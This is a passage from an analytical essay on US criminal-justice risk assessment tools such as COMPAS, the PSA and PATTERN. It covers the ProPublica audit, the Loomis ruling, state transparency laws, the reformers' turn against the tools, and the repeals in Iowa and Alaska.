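Courts can't choose between the two measures on arithmetic alone. A judge reading a score wants to know what it implies about the defendant, which favors Northpointe's measure. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares more about the chance of being wrongly labeled. A wrong label does more harm when it leads to jail than when it leads to a reminder call, so the decision framework matters at least as much as the formula. Both measures also depend on arrests, which reflect what police do as well as what defendants do. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in the second row comes from policing, and neither side could tell how much.

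ProPublica's audit was narrower than its reputation. It tested the scores for general and violent reoffending over two years but left out the score for failing to appear in court, although Broward used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions. It also did not show that the scores had put more people in jail. Higher scores went with slightly longer stays, but that could reflect poorer defendants' difficulty in paying bail. The judge who handled most of the county's release hearings said he hadn't relied on COMPAS "in a couple years." In the terms used for the PSA studies, the audit was a careful validation, and its question about race was unusually good.

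Nobody had to act on the article. A sheriff's official said that the county would review the findings, and Northpointe released the basics of its formula but kept the exact calculations secret. ProPublica did not do a comparable audit of the PSA, the Arnold Foundation's free rival to COMPAS, and it disclosed that the foundation was one of its funders. The article had its biggest effect on the wider debate about algorithms and on a case that the Wisconsin Supreme Court was about to decide.

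### What *Loomis* required of judges

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His sentencing report rated him high on all three COMPAS risk scales. It also included an instruction from the corrections department that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge cited the scores anyway when he ruled out probation.

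Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, the scores described groups instead of him, and the tool took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* on July 13, 2016. On secrecy, the court reasoned that he could see the scores, check the answers to the 21 questions listed in his report, and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. On group data, it held that a score can help a judge reach an individual sentence as long as it is one factor among several. It accepted the use of gender on the grounds that men reoffend more often, so a tool that ignored the difference would misjudge both sexes.

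The court then set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider them when judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but a score can't be the deciding factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

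- Northpointe has invoked its property rights to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study on people in Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
- Users must keep monitoring and readjusting the tools as populations change.

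The court cited ProPublica's findings, published less than two months earlier, along with studies by other states. In 2007 a California study had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 follow-up concluded that COMPAS was reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. The court did not order Northpointe to disclose the weights or Wisconsin to carry out the missing validation study, although the state had chosen COMPAS for all its corrections staff four years earlier. Judges who read the warning therefore know that no local study exists, but have to guess what one would have found.

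The rule about independent reasons is also easy to satisfy. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that they had not been decisive. Almost any judge could say the same, since a long criminal record raises the score and also justifies a harsh sentence without it. The best evidence that scores do change sentences is one judge's admission. In 2013, Judge James Babler of Barron County, Wisconsin, rejected a plea deal that would have given Paul Zilly a year in the county jail for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. He imposed two years in state prison, remarking that Zilly's risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be." According to ProPublica, a public defender appealed and called Northpointe's founder, Tim Brennan, as a witness. Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have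 chosen that figure had he not seen COMPAS, which suggests the scores had added six months.

While *Loomis* was pending, Wisconsin stopped putting COMPAS scores in its sentencing reports, so the lawsuit itself restricted the tool more than the ruling did. The vendor, equivant, was satisfied with the result and subtitled its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing." The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

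In 2010 the Indiana Supreme Court had already allowed sentencing judges to consider risk scores, but said the scores were not meant to set the total length of a sentence. These rulings did not cover bail hearings. Loomis had challenged only the use of risk scores at sentencing, so Wisconsin court commissioners could still read pretrial scores with no warning attached.

### Idaho and California write duties into law

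Legislatures had mostly passed laws telling courts to use risk assessment, but in 2019 two of them placed duties on the people who supplied and ran the tools. Idaho's House Bill 118 requires all documents, data and records used to build or validate a pretrial tool, and the written policies on its use, to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. When a court has considered a score, the defendant may review all the calculations and data behind it. No builder or user of a tool may claim a trade secret to keep these materials out of a civil or criminal case.

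A defendant at an Idaho bail hearing could therefore demand the weights that Wisconsin's court let Northpointe keep secret in Loomis's case. The law covers only pretrial tools, though, not sentencing scores like his. It also revealed little at first, because the Idaho counties that Mapping Pretrial Injustice identified were using versions of Colorado's tool, which public bodies had developed and published.

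Idaho's law doesn't require anyone to test a tool or specify what a court should do with one that fails. The original bill would have barred any tool not shown to be free of bias, but legislators removed that provision. That ban would have been hard to enforce, because a tool that passes Northpointe's test of bias will usually fail ProPublica's, and the bill didn't specify which test to use. Idaho left the testing to outsiders, so it depends on someone having the time, the skill and a reason to do it.

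Under California's Senate Bill 36, any pretrial services agency that uses a risk assessment tool had to validate it by July 1, 2021, and must do so again at least every three years. The statute defines validation more broadly than most researchers do, requiring agencies to measure how accurately the tool predicts missed court dates and new offenses and to look for "any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity. Agencies must publish these studies along with the tool's items, scoring and weights. The Judicial Council, which runs the state's court system, must keep a list of the agencies that comply and regularly publish data on release outcomes and possible bias.

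California's requirement to publish weights makes it hard for a vendor to sell a secret formula for bail decisions there. That may be one reason Northpointe's current agreement with the state's courts uses the PSA as its example. The law took effect, though voters later overturned the state's plan to replace cash bail with risk assessment.

There is some evidence of compliance. The Judicial Council carried out validation studies for counties in its state-funded pretrial pilot program and published them from 2021. Tuolumne County, one of the pilot counties, now publishes its own arrest-free rate for each PSA score, which lawyers on either side can cite. But the statute sets no fine for missing a deadline, and an agency that ignores the law mainly risks being left off the Council's list.

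Neither state required an outcome evaluation. A California county could validate its tool every three years and find that it predicts rearrest moderately well for every group, without ever learning whether judges were taking it into account. California law does require the state to collect data on release that would help answer that question.

### PATTERN, where the review came with the tool

In its 2014 letter, the Justice Department objected to two bills in Congress that would tie federal prisoners' time in custody to a "yet-to-be-created risk assessment instrument." Congress adopted the idea in the First Step Act, which became law in December 2018. The resulting tool, PATTERN, places each federal prisoner in one of four risk levels, from minimum to high, based on the estimated chance of reoffending after release. Prisoners earn time credits by completing programs, but in general only those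 with minimum or low scores can use them to leave prison sooner. Although PATTERN has nothing to do with bail, it is a useful comparison because the law that created it also set how often it had to be checked.

Every year the attorney general must review the tool, validate it statistically, and compare reoffending among prisoners with the same classification to find unwarranted differences between demographic groups. The attorney general must then revise the tool as appropriate to reduce those differences as far as possible. Congress had turned Holder's unanswered request into a recurring duty, but assigned it to the department that owned the tool.

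The Act also created an independent committee to advise on the design. According to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Statement for the Record*, the department named the committee's host about two and a half months after the committee was due to be set up. It chose the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, although the Act called for a nonpartisan organization with expertise in risk assessment tools. The coalition found no sign of such expertise in Hudson's published work.

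The Justice Department released PATTERN on July 19, 2019. In September, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and allies including the ACLU raised objections about race, gender and the lack of independent validation in their *Comment Letter to Department of Justice on PATTERN First Step Act* (2019). The department released a revised version of PATTERN in January 2020. It dropped two items, age at first arrest or conviction and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily, and gave prisoners more opportunity to lower their scores through their conduct.

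The annual reviews, which outside researchers carried out for the National Institute of Justice, began to appear in 2021. They found that PATTERN ranked prisoners well by the standards of the field, but that it overestimated the risk of general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones, and underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some groups. PATTERN therefore failed on the measure that Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS, since the same score corresponded to different reoffending rates in different groups. The review published in December 2021 also reported that scoring errors had put about 14,000 people in the wrong risk category.

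In 2022 the department fixed the tool's scoring errors and moved the cut-off points for general reoffending so that more Black and Hispanic men would qualify as minimum or low risk. Later reviews still found differences in accuracy between racial groups, and the mathematical limits on fairness suggest that some will remain however often the department adjusts the cut-offs.

Without the duty to review the tool each year, the errors might have gone unnoticed for much longer. But the correction came more than two years after the Bureau of Prisons began scoring people, and a prisoner wrongly rated medium risk could have lost the use of credits in the meantime. The department itself hired the reviewers, received their reports and decided how to correct the errors. The reviews are validation studies, so they don't show whether the credits reduce reoffending or whether prisoners with similar records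 now serve similar terms.

### How long each tool went without a check

The table gives the year officials first used each tool, the year outsiders first studied or audited its results or errors, and the year a law or ruling first governed its use anywhere. Kentucky's row covers the state's own tool, starting in the year state law began requiring judges to consider the scores.

| Tool | First use | First outcome evaluation or audit | Lag | First binding rule | Lag |
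|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's VPRAI | 2003 | 2015, experiment with a decision framework | 12 years | 1995, Pretrial Services Act | 8 years before use |
| Kentucky | 2011 | 2018, Stevenson's study | 7 years | 2011, House Bill 463 | None |
| COMPAS | 2001, New York probation | 2016, ProPublica | 15 years | 2016, *Loomis* | 15 years |
| PSA | 2013, Kentucky | 2018, Stevenson's study | 5 years | 2011, House Bill 463 | 2 years before use |
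| PATTERN | By January 2020 | 2021, first annual review | About 1 year | 2018, First Step Act | About 1 year before use |

The checks came late for every tool except PATTERN, but the length of the delay depends heavily on which start date and which check are used. For COMPAS, counting from Broward County's adoption in 2008 cuts the delay from 15 years to 8. Accepting the 2010 Florida State validation as a check cuts it to 2. *Loomis* came 4 years after Wisconsin began statewide use. Virginia's 12-year figure understates the delay, because the experiment tested training on the framework more than the scores, and one of its researchers had developed the VPRAI. Kentucky's delay is longer than 7 years, because its pretrial officers were already scoring defendants before 2011. PATTERN's short delay depends on counting a validation study that the tool's owner commissioned. By the stricter standard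 applied to the PSA, PATTERN has had no outcome evaluation.

The column of rules is even more sensitive to what counts as a rule. In four of the five rows, a law was in place by the time officials used the tool. This seems to contradict the idea that oversight came after adoption, but the early laws in Virginia and Kentucky mainly told officials to build or use a tool. Kentucky's law set a minimum standard by defining a risk assessment as a validated one, but it did not require anyone to study how the scores affected the jail population or racial disparities. If a binding rule must require repeated tests for bias, the first to cover the VPRAI, COMPAS or the PSA in pretrial use may be California's SB 36. The lags are then 16, 18 and 6 years respectively, or two years longer each if counted to the 2021 deadline. Under the same definition, PATTERN's rule still came before its first use.

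Each lag is also measured only to the first study or rule anywhere in the country. A county that adopted the PSA in 2015 gained a little from Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, but that study could not show what the county's own judges were doing. Many counties have no date to enter in the third column, and an average over the evaluated tools would leave those counties out.

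## How reformers came to oppose the tools

On May 10, 2017, five national groups of defense lawyers called on every US jurisdiction to use a validated pretrial risk assessment tool. Less than three years later, the Pretrial Justice Institute, the tools' most active promoter, said they had no place in a fair system. New evidence explains part of that change, but many reformers had also stopped thinking that better prediction was worth campaigning for.

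### The defense lawyers' two statements

The five groups, which included NACDL, signed the National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They called the tools "a necessary component of a fair pretrial release system," but their evidence didn't show that the tools were necessary. Washington, D.C., released 90% of arrested people without a financial bond, but its law also barred judges from using unaffordable bail to jail people. New Jersey's reform was only a few months old, and the figures from Multnomah County, Oregon, described juvenile cases. On race, the groups relied on the Arnold Foundation's finding that Black and white defendants in Kentucky failed at nearly the same rate at each risk level. Like Northpointe's similar defense of COMPAS, this finding didn't settle whether Black defendants were wrongly labeled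 high risk more often than white defendants.

The groups issued a revised *Joint Statement* (2019) that March. They now supported a tool only where local defense lawyers and affected communities expected it to reduce detention and racial bias. They dropped the success stories and added that scores should never justify detention. In a footnote, they explained that defenders in some places believed they could win fairer systems without the tools.

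They also weakened their own conditions. In 2017 they wrote that defense counsel "must" help choose the tool and "must" have time to learn what the score leaves out, but in 2019 they changed both to "should."

### The civil rights groups and the foundation

Other groups had objected from the start. Human Rights Watch came out against the tools entirely in July 2017, and more than a hundred New York community groups wrote to their governor that November. The same month, a group of academics sent *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (2017) about a bill that would have made the tools mandatory. The state senate had already passed it.

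On July 30, 2018, nineteen days after the Arnold Foundation opened the PSA to every jurisdiction, 119 organizations released *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a shared statement from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The ACLU, which had recommended risk assessment in 2011, signed it, as did the NAACP and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Public defenders in Brooklyn and Philadelphia also signed, but none of the five national defense groups did.

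The signers wanted jurisdictions to end secured money bail and release most people without using any tool. If a jurisdiction kept a tool, they said, it should never recommend detention and should express its predictions as the chance of success. They also wanted independent experts to retest the tool regularly, and defense counsel to be able to inspect and challenge the score. Their strictest condition was that a jurisdiction should withdraw any tool that did not, by itself, reduce the number of people detained, as confirmed by an independent audit. Few counties could have shown such a reduction, because most had changed several things at once.

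The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) replied the next day. It agreed that tools should be transparent, that independent researchers should validate them regularly, and that communities should have a say. It objected to the idea that scores take the decision away from judges, who could consider the information "or not." This was accurate for the PSA, but it was in tension with the foundation's claim, in the same reply, that the approach could reduce detention, because a score that judges may ignore can free people only if judges use it. The foundation did not respond to the demand that courts withdraw tools that failed to reduce detention.

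### Predictions from before the reform

Logan Koepke and David Robinson of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, helped to develop the shared statement. They had already argued in *Danger Ahead*, a draft article published in March 2018, that the tools make "zombie predictions." Developers build a tool from old cases, and when the jurisdiction later changes its bail system in ways that help people succeed, the scores still reflect the old system.

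Suppose 40 of every 100 people with the top score missed court in the old data, when nobody got reminders. In a New York City experiment, the most informative text messages cut missed court dates by 26%. The same reduction here would bring the 40 down to about 30, but the score would still correspond to 40%, and the local table might assign electronic monitoring to someone who needed only a text reminder.

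Koepke and Robinson compared what the developers of two tools had projected for the highest category with what happened later:

| Tool and outcome | Projected | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's tool, missed court, Denver (2014) | 49% | 23% |
| Colorado's tool, missed court, Mesa County (2014) | 49% | 15% |
| Colorado's tool, new offense, Denver (2014) | 42% | 20% |
| Colorado's tool, new offense, Mesa County (2014) | 42% | 28% |
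| PSA, missed court, validation sites | 40% | 30% |
| PSA, new arrest, validation sites | 55% | 52% |

The gaps for Colorado's tool are large, but reform can't explain all of them. In 2012, Denver's staff were already placing 22% of defendants in the highest category, against a projected 8%, and the governor didn't sign the state's new bail law until May 2013. A category with nearly three times as many people as expected will usually include some who are less risky. Koepke and Robinson acknowledged that they could not tell why so many people were placed there.

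Old data from somewhere else can also understate risk. In New Mexico's recent validation, 51.5% of released felony defendants with the highest score missed court, more than the PSA's developers had projected. This supports Koepke and Robinson's remedy of using recent local data and continuing to compare predictions with results better than it supports their forecast that the scores would be too high.

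### The academics' letter and MacArthur's neutrality

In a June 2019 letter, 18 researchers in law, statistics, computer science and anthropology told a commission of the Illinois Supreme Court that no technical fix could solve the tools' problems and that it should turn to other reforms (Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*). By the time Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle announced the letter on the MIT Media Lab's website, 27 people had signed it. One signer was Cathy O'Neil, whom the Arnold Foundation had named to its advisory board on pretrial research a year earlier.

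Some of the letter's backers repeated the argument in the *New York Times* in July. Two days later, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) replied in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* that the letter misdescribed how the tools work and that giving up on them would leave things as they were.

The MacArthur Foundation's Safety and Justice Challenge had helped places such as Spokane County expand their use of risk tools. In an undated statement, the foundation wrote that it "neither promotes nor discourages" the tools and that local officials should decide, in consultation with the communities most affected. It offered the places in its network help with adopting a tool and advice on alternatives.

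It also funded the debate over the tools, through a project on pretrial risk whose members included Robinson, Koepke, Desmarais and the law professor John Monahan. For that project, Desmarais co-wrote an introduction to the tools, meant for judges and lawyers, and Robinson and Koepke (2019) explained in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* why civil rights groups wanted to abolish them.

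### The Institute's reversal

The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had supported pretrial risk assessment tools, came out against them on February 7, 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* explained that staff had expected the tools, together with an end to money bonds, to reduce jail populations. Some places had released many more people, they wrote, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both. "We made a mistake," they added, by not including people with direct experience of jail when they drew up their plans. They said they had heard the objections about three years earlier but had been too focused on fighting cash bail to listen.

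The Institute had always opposed using scores to decide on detention, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring. By then the tools were in wide use. The Institute invited courts that had adopted a tool "at our encouragement" to get in touch, but it had no authority to do more.

The Pretrial Justice Institute set out its reasons in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments* that November, the month California's voters rejected Proposition 25. It noted in a footnote that King County, Washington, had decided against using the tools in its superior courts in 2012, partly for fear of adding to racial disparities in its jails. So at least one local government had weighed the main objection a year before the PSA existed.

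James Austin, a criminologist at the JFA Institute, replied in an open letter with Desmarais and Monahan, which 18 other researchers endorsed. One of them was Matthew DeMichele, who had validated the PSA in Kentucky with the Arnold Foundation's money. The Utah Judicial Council's *Standing Committee on Pretrial Release and Supervision Meeting Agenda* (2021) includes both papers because Utah's court officials considered them in their annual review of the PSA. Desmarais and colleagues then turned the letter into the journal article *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They wrote that "the benchmark is not perfection" and compared the tools with what courts would otherwise do, which was to let a judge skim a file for a few minutes and, very often, set cash bail.

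### Policing bias in the data

The Institute's main charge was that the tools learn from biased records, and it went through the common factors one by one. Police arrest Black people for drug offenses 2.7 times as often as white people, though both use and sell drugs at about the same rates. A study of 10,753 San Francisco cases found that Black defendants' cases took 90 days on average to resolve, compared with 77.5 for white defendants. A slower case leaves more time for a new arrest while the old charge is still open, and such an arrest raises the person's PSA scores.

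Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin had responded to a similar criticism in 2019 by saying that most tools, including the PSA, do not rely on arrest records. That is mostly true of the PSA's nine factors, which rely mainly on convictions. But one factor is an open charge, which is unproven, and the PSA's developers chose the factors partly for how well they predicted new arrests, so policing also affects the outcome the score is meant to predict.

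Austin, Desmarais and Monahan gave a stronger answer in their open letter. They accepted that any assessment based on official records carries some bias, but pointed out that judges read the same records and can also see the defendant's race, and that nobody can inspect how a judge weighs the information. They were wrong to accuse the Institute of basing its case for racial bias on ProPublica's study of COMPAS, which the November paper does not cite. The Institute had used a study of 175,000 people arrested in New York City, which tested a hypothetical high-risk category. Among people who were not arrested again, that category would have included 23% of Black defendants, 17% of Hispanic defendants and 10% of white defendants.

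Everyone in this exchange accepted that the data are biased. They disagreed about the empirical question of whether judges who see a biased score treat people more unequally than judges who don't. The Dane County trial found no significant difference, and the studies of Kentucky conflict. So neither side has shown that the tools generally widen racial gaps or that they narrow them, as the reform coalition had promised. Experiments cannot settle whether a court may justify using a biased record by arguing that a judge's own reading of it would be no better.

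### Violence and flight

Barabas and colleagues reported that 8% of the people the PSA flagged for violence were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 2% of those it did not flag. Suppose a county releases 1,000 people and the PSA flags 100 of them. At those rates, police would arrest eight of the flagged people and 18 of the other 900 for violent crimes. Jailing all 100 flagged people would prevent eight of those 26 arrests and detain 92 people who would not have been arrested for violence.

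The academics concluded from figures like these that no tool can tell one person's risk of violence from another's. That goes too far, since the flagged group is four times as likely to be arrested for violence. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin correctly replied that the tools estimate relative risk and do it better than chance. But relative risk is enough only for some purposes, such as choosing whom a county should call with a reminder. A judge deciding whether to jail someone needs to know how dangerous the person is, and about one in 12 people in the flagged group will be arrested for violence. Better data won't change that figure much while violence is so rare. The two sides could agree on every figure and still disagree about how many people a county may jail to prevent one violent arrest.

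The Institute made a similar point about flight. Only about 3% of released felony defendants miss court and are still missing a year later, but the tools count every missed hearing, including those of people who couldn't find childcare or get off work. For that broader outcome, the PSA's AUC in Kentucky was 0.644, and the Institute noted that researchers in many disciplines call anything under 0.7 poor. Criminal justice researchers accept lower figures because unaided judges predict less accurately. The Institute argued that no one should lose their liberty because of a prediction this weak, whatever judges would do without it.

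### "High risk" people who mostly succeed

In the PSA's Kentucky data, police arrested 26% of the highest-scoring group before trial, and 32% of the group with the highest failure-to-appear scores missed court. Most people would not guess those numbers from the words "high risk." An advocate who works in many jurisdictions told Koepke and Robinson that when he asked court officials what the phrase meant, many didn't know and some guessed a better-than-even chance of a new offense. Barabas and colleagues cited an experiment on the commitment of sex offenders in which people guessed that offenders labeled "moderate-high" reoffended at more than twice the real rate.

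Austin, Desmarais and Monahan conceded most of this. They agreed that courts should report the chance of success. They added that the public knows how often released people succeed largely because researchers study these tools. A defense lawyer can cite those success rates to argue for a client's release.

Even with better wording, someone has to decide whether a 26% chance of arrest justifies weekly check-ins. Koepke and Robinson objected that officials usually decide this in private, as if it were a technical matter. Their later brief cites a Pew survey in which at least two-thirds of Americans, when given the underlying numbers, supported releasing people whom the tools often label moderate- or high-risk. A local table that calls for supervising or detaining those people may therefore be stricter than voters would choose.

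### Scores as a reason to detain

Critics also warned that a risk score would make detention look scientific. In the Institute's 2019 survey, 73% of counties with a tool said they used it to decide between release and detention. Koepke and Robinson pointed to New Jersey, where officials had expected recommendations for release without conditions in 27% of cases and for detention in 5%. In 2017, judges released 7.5% without conditions and detained 18%. In Montgomery County, Maryland, which also used a tool, the share of defendants held without bail rose from 3.4% to 19.3% in a year.

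These figures look worse than they are. Maryland's highest court had just told judges that they could not jail people for being unable to pay bail. Some judges who would once have set bail that defendants could not pay presumably began ordering detention openly, so the rise in such orders may overstate any rise in jailing. New Jersey detained fewer people overall after its reform. And where judges go beyond what the local table recommends, the score is not clearly the cause, though Esthappan's interviews suggest that judges can use it as a justification.

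Both sides cited the same research on detention rates. The open letter listed a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues as evidence that tools reduce detention. Robinson and Koepke quoted the review's conclusion that the evidence for such reductions is weak. The letter also cited MDRC's studies of New Jersey and Mecklenburg County, which measured the combined effects of several reforms. Desmarais and colleagues left out those two studies when they made the same point in the journal article.

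The letter blamed judges for jail populations that had not fallen. The brief by Stevenson and Doleac for the American Constitution Society supports this, since judges in both states it covered barely changed their decisions. But the critics could accept the same finding and conclude that reformers should limit what judges may do instead of advising them.

Koepke and Robinson's longer-term worry was about constitutional law. Basing reform on scores for the risk of a new arrest means accepting that courts may jail people as dangerous. The Supreme Court accepted this only in 1987, and some reformers still hope to overturn the ruling. Evaluating a county's jail cannot test the worry, but it has some historical support, since reformers in the 1960s also intended their scales to free people.

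### A step forward or a substitute

Both sides wanted much the same system. Desmarais and colleagues quoted the Institute's vision of few people eligible for detention, thorough hearings and help getting to court, and wrote "We agree." The two sides disagreed about what would happen until that system existed. Under state laws, judges must consider criminal history and missed court dates, so judges in a county that drops its tool still weigh those facts, but without a formula. The Institute acknowledged that judges who did this would reproduce the bias less transparently.

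Its solution was to have judges make that guess about far fewer people. Under the plan in Robinson and Koepke's brief, the law would require automatic release for whole categories of defendants, such as everyone charged with a misdemeanor. Others would get a hearing before a court imposed any conditions. Courts could detain people only on a narrow set of serious charges, and only if a prosecutor asked for detention and proved the need for it.

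Such rules can still use scores. Kentucky's automatic release program relied on one, and Robinson and Koepke acknowledged that some opponents of the tools would accept a package of reforms that included a tool.

The hardest disagreement was about strategy. Many civil rights advocates feared that counties would install a tool and then stop pursuing other reforms. Researchers could test that by comparing later reforms in counties with a tool and similar counties without one, but neither the Institute nor its critics offered such a comparison. Without it, the choice of whether to support the tools depends on how much unfairness a person will accept now for a change that may come later. The defendant in Dane County who could not easily raise $300 had good reason to want the score that recommended his release, even if the system that produced it was unjust.

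The tools' supporters did change their position. NAPSA, the professional association of pretrial agencies, still favors pretrial tools in its standards, but only transparent, not-for-profit ones that have passed local tests. In June 2021, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research told courts to remove detention and money bail from their PSA tables, to stop raising a person's level because of the charge, and to avoid red and orange, which make people look dangerous. The guidance met some of the demands in the shared statement, nearly three years later, but it was not binding, and not every court has followed it.

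## What repeal changed and what stayed in use

Between 2018 and 2021, legislators or voters in four states acted against laws or programs built on pretrial risk scores, but only Iowa stopped giving judges the scores. Alaska kept its tool but no longer let it direct release decisions. Utah repealed a bail law, but its courts continued to use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). California's voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with risk scores, which left counties with both cash bail and risk scores.

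| State | What it had adopted | Who moved against it | What they removed | What judges used afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | PSA pilot in four counties | Republican legislators, after talks with bail companies | The PSA, at the end of 2018 | Bond schedule and staff recommendations |
| Alaska | Presumption of release tied to a score | Governor and legislators of both parties | The presumption, in July 2019 | The score as one item on a list |
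| Utah | Statewide PSA, then a 2020 bail law | Legislators, with support from sheriffs | The 2020 law, in early 2021 | The PSA, under a compromise law |
| California | 2018 law replacing cash bail with scores | Bail companies, police groups, civil rights groups | The whole law, before it took effect | Cash bail, with scores in some counties |

### Iowa's shortened experiment

Polk County, which includes Des Moines, began giving judges PSA scores in January 2018. Scott and Woodbury counties joined in March and Linn County in July. According to *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts* (2019), an article on the left-leaning state politics site Bleeding Heartland, court officials had racial imbalance in the justice system in mind when they introduced the tool. A few months in, Scott County's judges were following its recommendations only 35% of the time.

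That spring Gary Worthan, the Republican in charge of the justice budget in the Iowa House, added a clause to a spending bill that would have ended the pilot. Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018) reports that he feared the program would release people who commit major crimes and complained that legislators were "not privy to the computer program" behind the scores. The second complaint was weak because the PSA only adds up points for nine facts, and a legislator could learn how it works from a one-page table.

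Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed the clause on June 1, 2018, but she told executive agencies to stop taking part in the pilot after December 31. Judges depended on the Department of Corrections for the data, so she did not need to forbid them to read the scores. She wanted the results analyzed before anyone considered a new law.

Her deadline left too little time for a proper analysis. The Harvard group behind the Dane County trial had begun a randomized trial in Polk and Linn counties, in which judges would see the PSA for half of their defendants. The group planned to randomize cases for two years and then follow them for two more. Randomization lasted one year in Polk County and less than six months in Linn County.

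The group delivered a report in December 2018, as the foundation had asked, and warned that it was too early to be useful. Few cases had finished, and those were not typical, because a case that ends within months tends to be simple and gives the defendant little time to miss a hearing. In the limited data available, the researchers found no credible evidence that the PSA had raised or lowered jailing, missed court dates or new crime. They recommended letting the study finish.

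The conservative group Americans for Prosperity wanted to keep the PSA. Its state director told Bleeding Heartland that his talks with the governor's staff had centered on finding data to justify an extension, and that "the Harvard study failed to provide that data." The state had stopped the trial early and had no results to consider.

Bail companies had an interest in the outcome. Worthan acknowledged that he had "talked to people in the bail bonds business," according to Bleeding Heartland (2018). Lederman Bail Bonds, the largest such company in the Midwest, hired lobbyists before the 2018 session. A Des Moines lawyer attacked the PSA in two newspaper columns without disclosing that some of his law partners were Lederman lobbyists.

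By the site's tally, Joshua Lederman, one of the brothers who run the company, gave Republican legislative candidates $1,100 in 2017 and $28,050 in 2018. He also gave the governor's campaign $10,100 between October 2017 and September 2018. About three-quarters of that came three months after she had set the end date, so it doesn't look like a simple payment for her decision. Worthan received only $1,000. The donations do show that the company's side had the money and the motive to keep lobbying after the pilot had lost its first political fight.

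In May 2019, Reynolds signed a justice budget, the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 615* (2019), that bars courts from using the PSA until the legislature specifically authorizes it. The clause's wording matches a 2018 amendment, the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2492 H-8443*. House Republicans had voted down a Democratic attempt to remove the clause after Worthan defended it for less than a minute. The state's judicial branch said it had no plans to ask for authorization.

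Polk County has since lost its supervised release program as well. Its sheriff, Kevin Schneider, told county supervisors in 2025 that about 200 people who waited in jail between November 2023 and May 2025 would otherwise probably have been on supervised release. He estimated that restoring the program would save the county at least $550,000 a year, according to Axios' *Polk sheriff pushes to revive pretrial jail release program* (2025). So the jail costs that had made sheriffs receptive to risk scores remained after the scores were gone.

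### Alaska kept the score and removed its force

Alaska's tool had far more legal force than Iowa's. Senate Bill 91, a 2016 overhaul of the state's criminal law, tied the release decision to a score that the Department of Corrections calculated. Judges had to presume release without money bail unless clear and convincing evidence showed that no other condition would bring the defendant back to court and keep people safe. KTOO's *New pretrial system scales back cash bail, increases monitoring* (2018) reported that judges began using the scores in January 2018 and that a new Pretrial Enforcement Division with 60 officers monitored people on release.

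Governor Michael Dunleavy asked the legislature for a crime bill in 2019, and legislators used House Bill 49 to undo Senate Bill 91. On May 16, six negotiators from the two chambers settled the final text. According to the Alaska State Legislature's *Conference Committee on HB 49* (2019), Senator Mike Shower reported "a lot of consternation about the risk assessment tool." The negotiators had agreed to keep it anyway, on the understanding that judges could disregard it. Senator Shirley Hughes added that the score would have "no weight or power or authority." The score became one of 12 items for a judge to consider.

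In a letter to the governor, the Alaska Department of Law (2019) explained that the new law separated the release decision from the score and lowered the standard of proof from clear and convincing evidence to a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that only money bail would bring a defendant back to court. That meets the new standard. It would probably have fallen short of the old one, which lawyers often put at around 75%, and the judge would have had to release the defendant without money bail.

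Judges must now presume that a defendant charged with one of the most serious crimes, or with any crime involving domestic violence, is dangerous and likely to miss court. The defendant can rebut this presumption. Before the change, judges started from the defendant's risk score.

The Alaskan reversal dates from 2019, though Wenzelburger and König give 2020 in their text and 2019 under their map. The legislature's record and the Department of Law's letter show that the bill passed through the conference committee in May 2019 and that its bail provisions took effect on July 1. Those sources also show that the risk assessment tool was not repealed. The state statute, as published by FindLaw in January 2025, still requires pretrial officers to run a risk assessment before a defendant's first appearance and make a recommendation to the court. The state data commission's 2024 report, posted by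 ANDVSA (2025), a network of victims' organizations, lists pretrial risk assessment as part of booking.

The legislators again did not wait for evidence. Representative Matt Claman, one of the committee's two chairs, told the meeting that the University of Alaska Anchorage would probably have research on the tool ready by the end of June, about six weeks later. The negotiators had considered adding a peer review of the tool but dropped the idea as too complicated.

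At the same meeting, a deputy commissioner of corrections acknowledged that the department had never issued the regulations needed to comply with the law on the tool. For more than 16 months, the score had determined which legal presumption a defendant got without those regulations in place. The department promised to write them as the legislature was taking away the score's legal force.

### Utah repealed a law and kept the tool

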